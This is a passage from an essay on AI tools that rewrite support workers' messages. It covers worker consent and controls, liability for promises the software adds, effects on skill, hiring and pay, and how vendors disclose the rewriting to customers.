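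CXM's *Krisp Expands Accent Conversion to British English, Targeting UK-Facing Offshore Operations* asks whether workers have a meaningful choice or must use the software to serve British accounts. A worker who can refuse only by giving up the account has very little choice. CX Today's *Can You Understand Me Now?*, an article about introducing Sanas's product, recommends presenting it as a choice and not as enforced uniformity, but employers don't have to follow this advice.

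Refusing a rewrite also requires seeing it. The clearest descriptions of what workers see come from translation tools, which could be models for rewriting tools:

- In Language IO's *Translating messages in Chat, Messaging, and Tickets in Zendesk*, one setting decides whether a click sends the translation at once or puts it in the text box for the worker to check.
- According to Google Cloud's *Live Translation in the Chat Adapter*, workers by default see their own messages as they typed them, while the customer receives a translation.
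- Staff at the software company GitLab can click "Show translation" to see what the customer received, according to GitLab's *Agent Workspace*.
- Swifteq, which makes add-ons for the support system Zendesk, can save the worker's original as an internal note.

Without such controls, two people can finish a chat with different records of it. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) describes systems that transform each person's messages so much that the participants no longer share one conversation. The designers see this as a way to help people communicate, but it is alarming for a worker accused of promising Tuesday, whose own screen may not show the promise.

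Workers can't unsend a message that a customer has read, but they can correct it. They might type, "I meant that it should arrive by Tuesday, but I can't promise." An automatic rewriter could change that correction too, so workers need a way to send some messages untouched. Sher's *Understanding translation behavior in Intercom* describes useful partial controls. Staff can turn off translation in a single conversation, though this changes only what they see, and can flag a translation that has the wrong meaning. A rewriter could have a similar switch for outgoing messages.

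Workers genuinely consent only if the company shows them examples of the changes before they agree, lets them reject a change without missing their targets, and tells them what customers received. A worker who has all this and still chooses automatic rewriting has no obvious grievance. But that worker has agreed only to have their own words changed, not to mislead the customer.

### Who answers for a promise the model added

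The company should answer to the customer for errors in rewritten messages. According to State of AI's *AI and Customer-Facing Disclosure*, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible in February 2024 after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and awarded the customer about 812 Canadian dollars. Unlike a chatbot, a rewriter starts from a worker's draft, but the customer should still be protected.

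Responsibility inside the company depends on who could have prevented the mistake. With automatic rewriting, the worker couldn't, so blame should fall on whoever chose or configured the software. When workers review the rewrite, one who had time to compare the two sentences and missed "will" shares some of the blame. A hurried worker shares much less, because the manager who set the time target made careful reading unlikely.

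The company should honour version C if it can, perhaps by paying for a courier. If it can't, it should apologise for its own mistake. Saying "Our representative gave you incorrect information" would blame the worker for a sentence they didn't write.

### Skill, hiring and pay

Workers can't learn from rewrites they never see, and they may find this out when they apply for a job that doesn't use the software. A worker could reasonably ask to see the changes for this reason alone.

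Some workers might also care about losing their own style. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) studies whether everyday AI rewriting weakens the habits of punctuation, rhythm and word choice that distinguish one writer from another. Few people express much of their personality in a message about a parcel, but someone who answers customers all day may be fond of a particular sign-off.

Software can also open jobs to people whom employers would otherwise reject. Periatt gives the example of Trajector, which built its Philippine operation around rural hiring and Sanas's software, and loses 0.8% of its workers a month, compared with an industry norm of 5–10%. It is unclear how much the software contributes to this. Rural workers may stay because there are few other office jobs nearby or because the company treats them well in other ways.

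Wider hiring could also reduce pay. If employers no longer need people who write excellent English, they have less reason to pay extra for it. A worker in Manila who spent years perfecting her English could lose her advantage over someone who gets similar sentences from a model, while that person gains a job. Outsourcing locations compete in the same way. Sandeep Marwah, an executive at the outsourcing company HGS, told McCann that HGS favours South Africa partly because workers' accents there don't need software. A tool that makes workers in Pune sound British reduces that advantage. None of this wrongs anyone by itself, but it explains why workers might disagree about the software even if it worked perfectly.

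### What companies tell customers now

Vendors disagree about whether customers need a notice when a person approves the AI's text. Talkdesk recommends one for its two rewriting tools: "This text was generated with the assistance of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) system." The notice includes a warning that such content may be incomplete or wrong. Talkdesk advises companies to show it before the conversation starts, and to repeat it if the conversation is long or the customer asks whether the worker is human. It leaves the companies responsible for showing the notice.

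The wording is cautious but doesn't suit rewriting very well. "This text" makes little sense before there is any text, and "generated" overstates a change as small as a corrected comma. Most people who asked "Are you human?" and got this notice in reply would think the answer was no.

Conduit, which sells AI messaging software, takes the opposite view. Under its *AI disclosure*, a person who reviews and approves an AI draft "is" the sender, so the message carries no label. When the AI replies on its own, a company can turn on a sign-off such as "Acme Rentals's AI", which appears only on the first of several AI messages in a row. Companies can write their own sign-off, but it must mention AI and can't deny that AI wrote the message. The equivalent rule for rewriters would forbid labeling an automatic rewrite "written personally by our team".

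Zendesk's *Understanding conversation translation* describes a "Translated by AI" label. It appears only if a company's administrator turns it on, and companies must ask Zendesk's support staff to add or remove it in live chats. Zendesk's tools for making a worker's reply friendlier, longer or more formal are on by default, and its instructions for managing them mention no label for customers. Perhaps translation gets a label because its mistakes are easier to notice, but customers may need a warning more when mistakes are hard to notice.

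GitLab doesn't notify customers when its staff turn on translation. Swifteq lets companies add a disclaimer before or after a translated reply, and translates the disclaimer too. eDesk's *AI disclosure* covers replies with no human author and begins, "This reply was written by AI," which would be false for a message that a worker wrote and AI rewrote.

*Multilingual Chat Support With a Small (Mostly Monolingual) Team*, a guide from the chat software company My LiveChat, has the best wording: "I'm using translation — tell me if anything reads wrong." The customer learns from this that a person is there and what the software does, and is invited to question mistakes. A support worker could adapt it to "I write these messages and software edits my English. Please ask if anything is unclear." If the rewriting is automatic, "software edits my English before you see it" would be more exact.

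Companies can also word a notice so favorably that customers learn very little from it. Baghdasaryan told McCann that Krisp advises its clients to disclose accent conversion clearly, in the phone menu or by asking callers to opt in. He suggests describing it as a tool that improves communication and quality without affecting identity. According to CXM, Krisp says just 1% of customers mention noticing a change, so the notice is the only way most would find out.

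### Answering truthfully when asked

A company that doesn't disclose the rewriting at the start of a chat should still let workers answer direct questions truthfully. "Are you a bot?", "Did you write this yourself?" and "Where are you?" need different answers. The worker in Pune could say, "I'm a person, and I write the messages. Software edits my English before you see them." A company that hides an automatic rewriter from its workers makes them give false answers without knowing it.

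Workers needn't tell an abusive customer where they live. A worker can politely say "I can't share my location" and still tell the truth about everything else, but saying "I'm in Leeds" when they aren't would be a lie. The rewriting tool must also leave such refusals unchanged.

Relying on customers to ask has a weakness. Jessy Van Steenkiste, a lawyer at the AI company Parloa, told Roche that by the time a caller has to ask whether they are talking to a voice bot, the moment for building trust has passed. Her point applies less to rewriting, because the customer is right to think that a person is there. But few people would think to ask whether software had changed "should" to "will".

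### Comparing the three kinds of disclosure

| Kind of disclosure | Cost | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| General notice at the start | One sentence, plus the risk of losing some trust | Reaches everyone who reads it, but doesn't show which messages changed |
| Label on each rewritten message | Clutter; saved drafts, if customers can open the original | Shows which messages changed and, with the draft, how |
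| Disclosure on request | Training, records and honest answers | Helps only customers who think to ask |

Labels on every message would become tiresome. Talkdesk's full notice has 22 words, which is longer than the 18-word message in version B. An icon takes less space. Microsoft puts one above translated messages in Teams, and Google's *Use Automatic Translation in Chat* describes a toggle that reveals the original text. In both cases, however, the reader has turned on the translation, and the sender has already sent everyone the original.

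A "Show original" button would let any customer see the mistakes a support worker wanted to fix, and perhaps mock them. Workers should have a say before a company adds one. The company could instead keep workers' drafts for a limited time. If a customer disputed a date, price or promise, a supervisor could check the draft and tell the customer what the worker wrote, without showing every misspelling.

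If a worker approves changes to spelling and grammar and has time to read them, telling customers only if they ask seems enough, because they lose nothing by not knowing. Automatic rewriting needs a general notice because the worker can't vouch for the final wording and customers have no other reason to question it. A company that finds this notice embarrassing could let its workers approve each message instead, which would take a few seconds.
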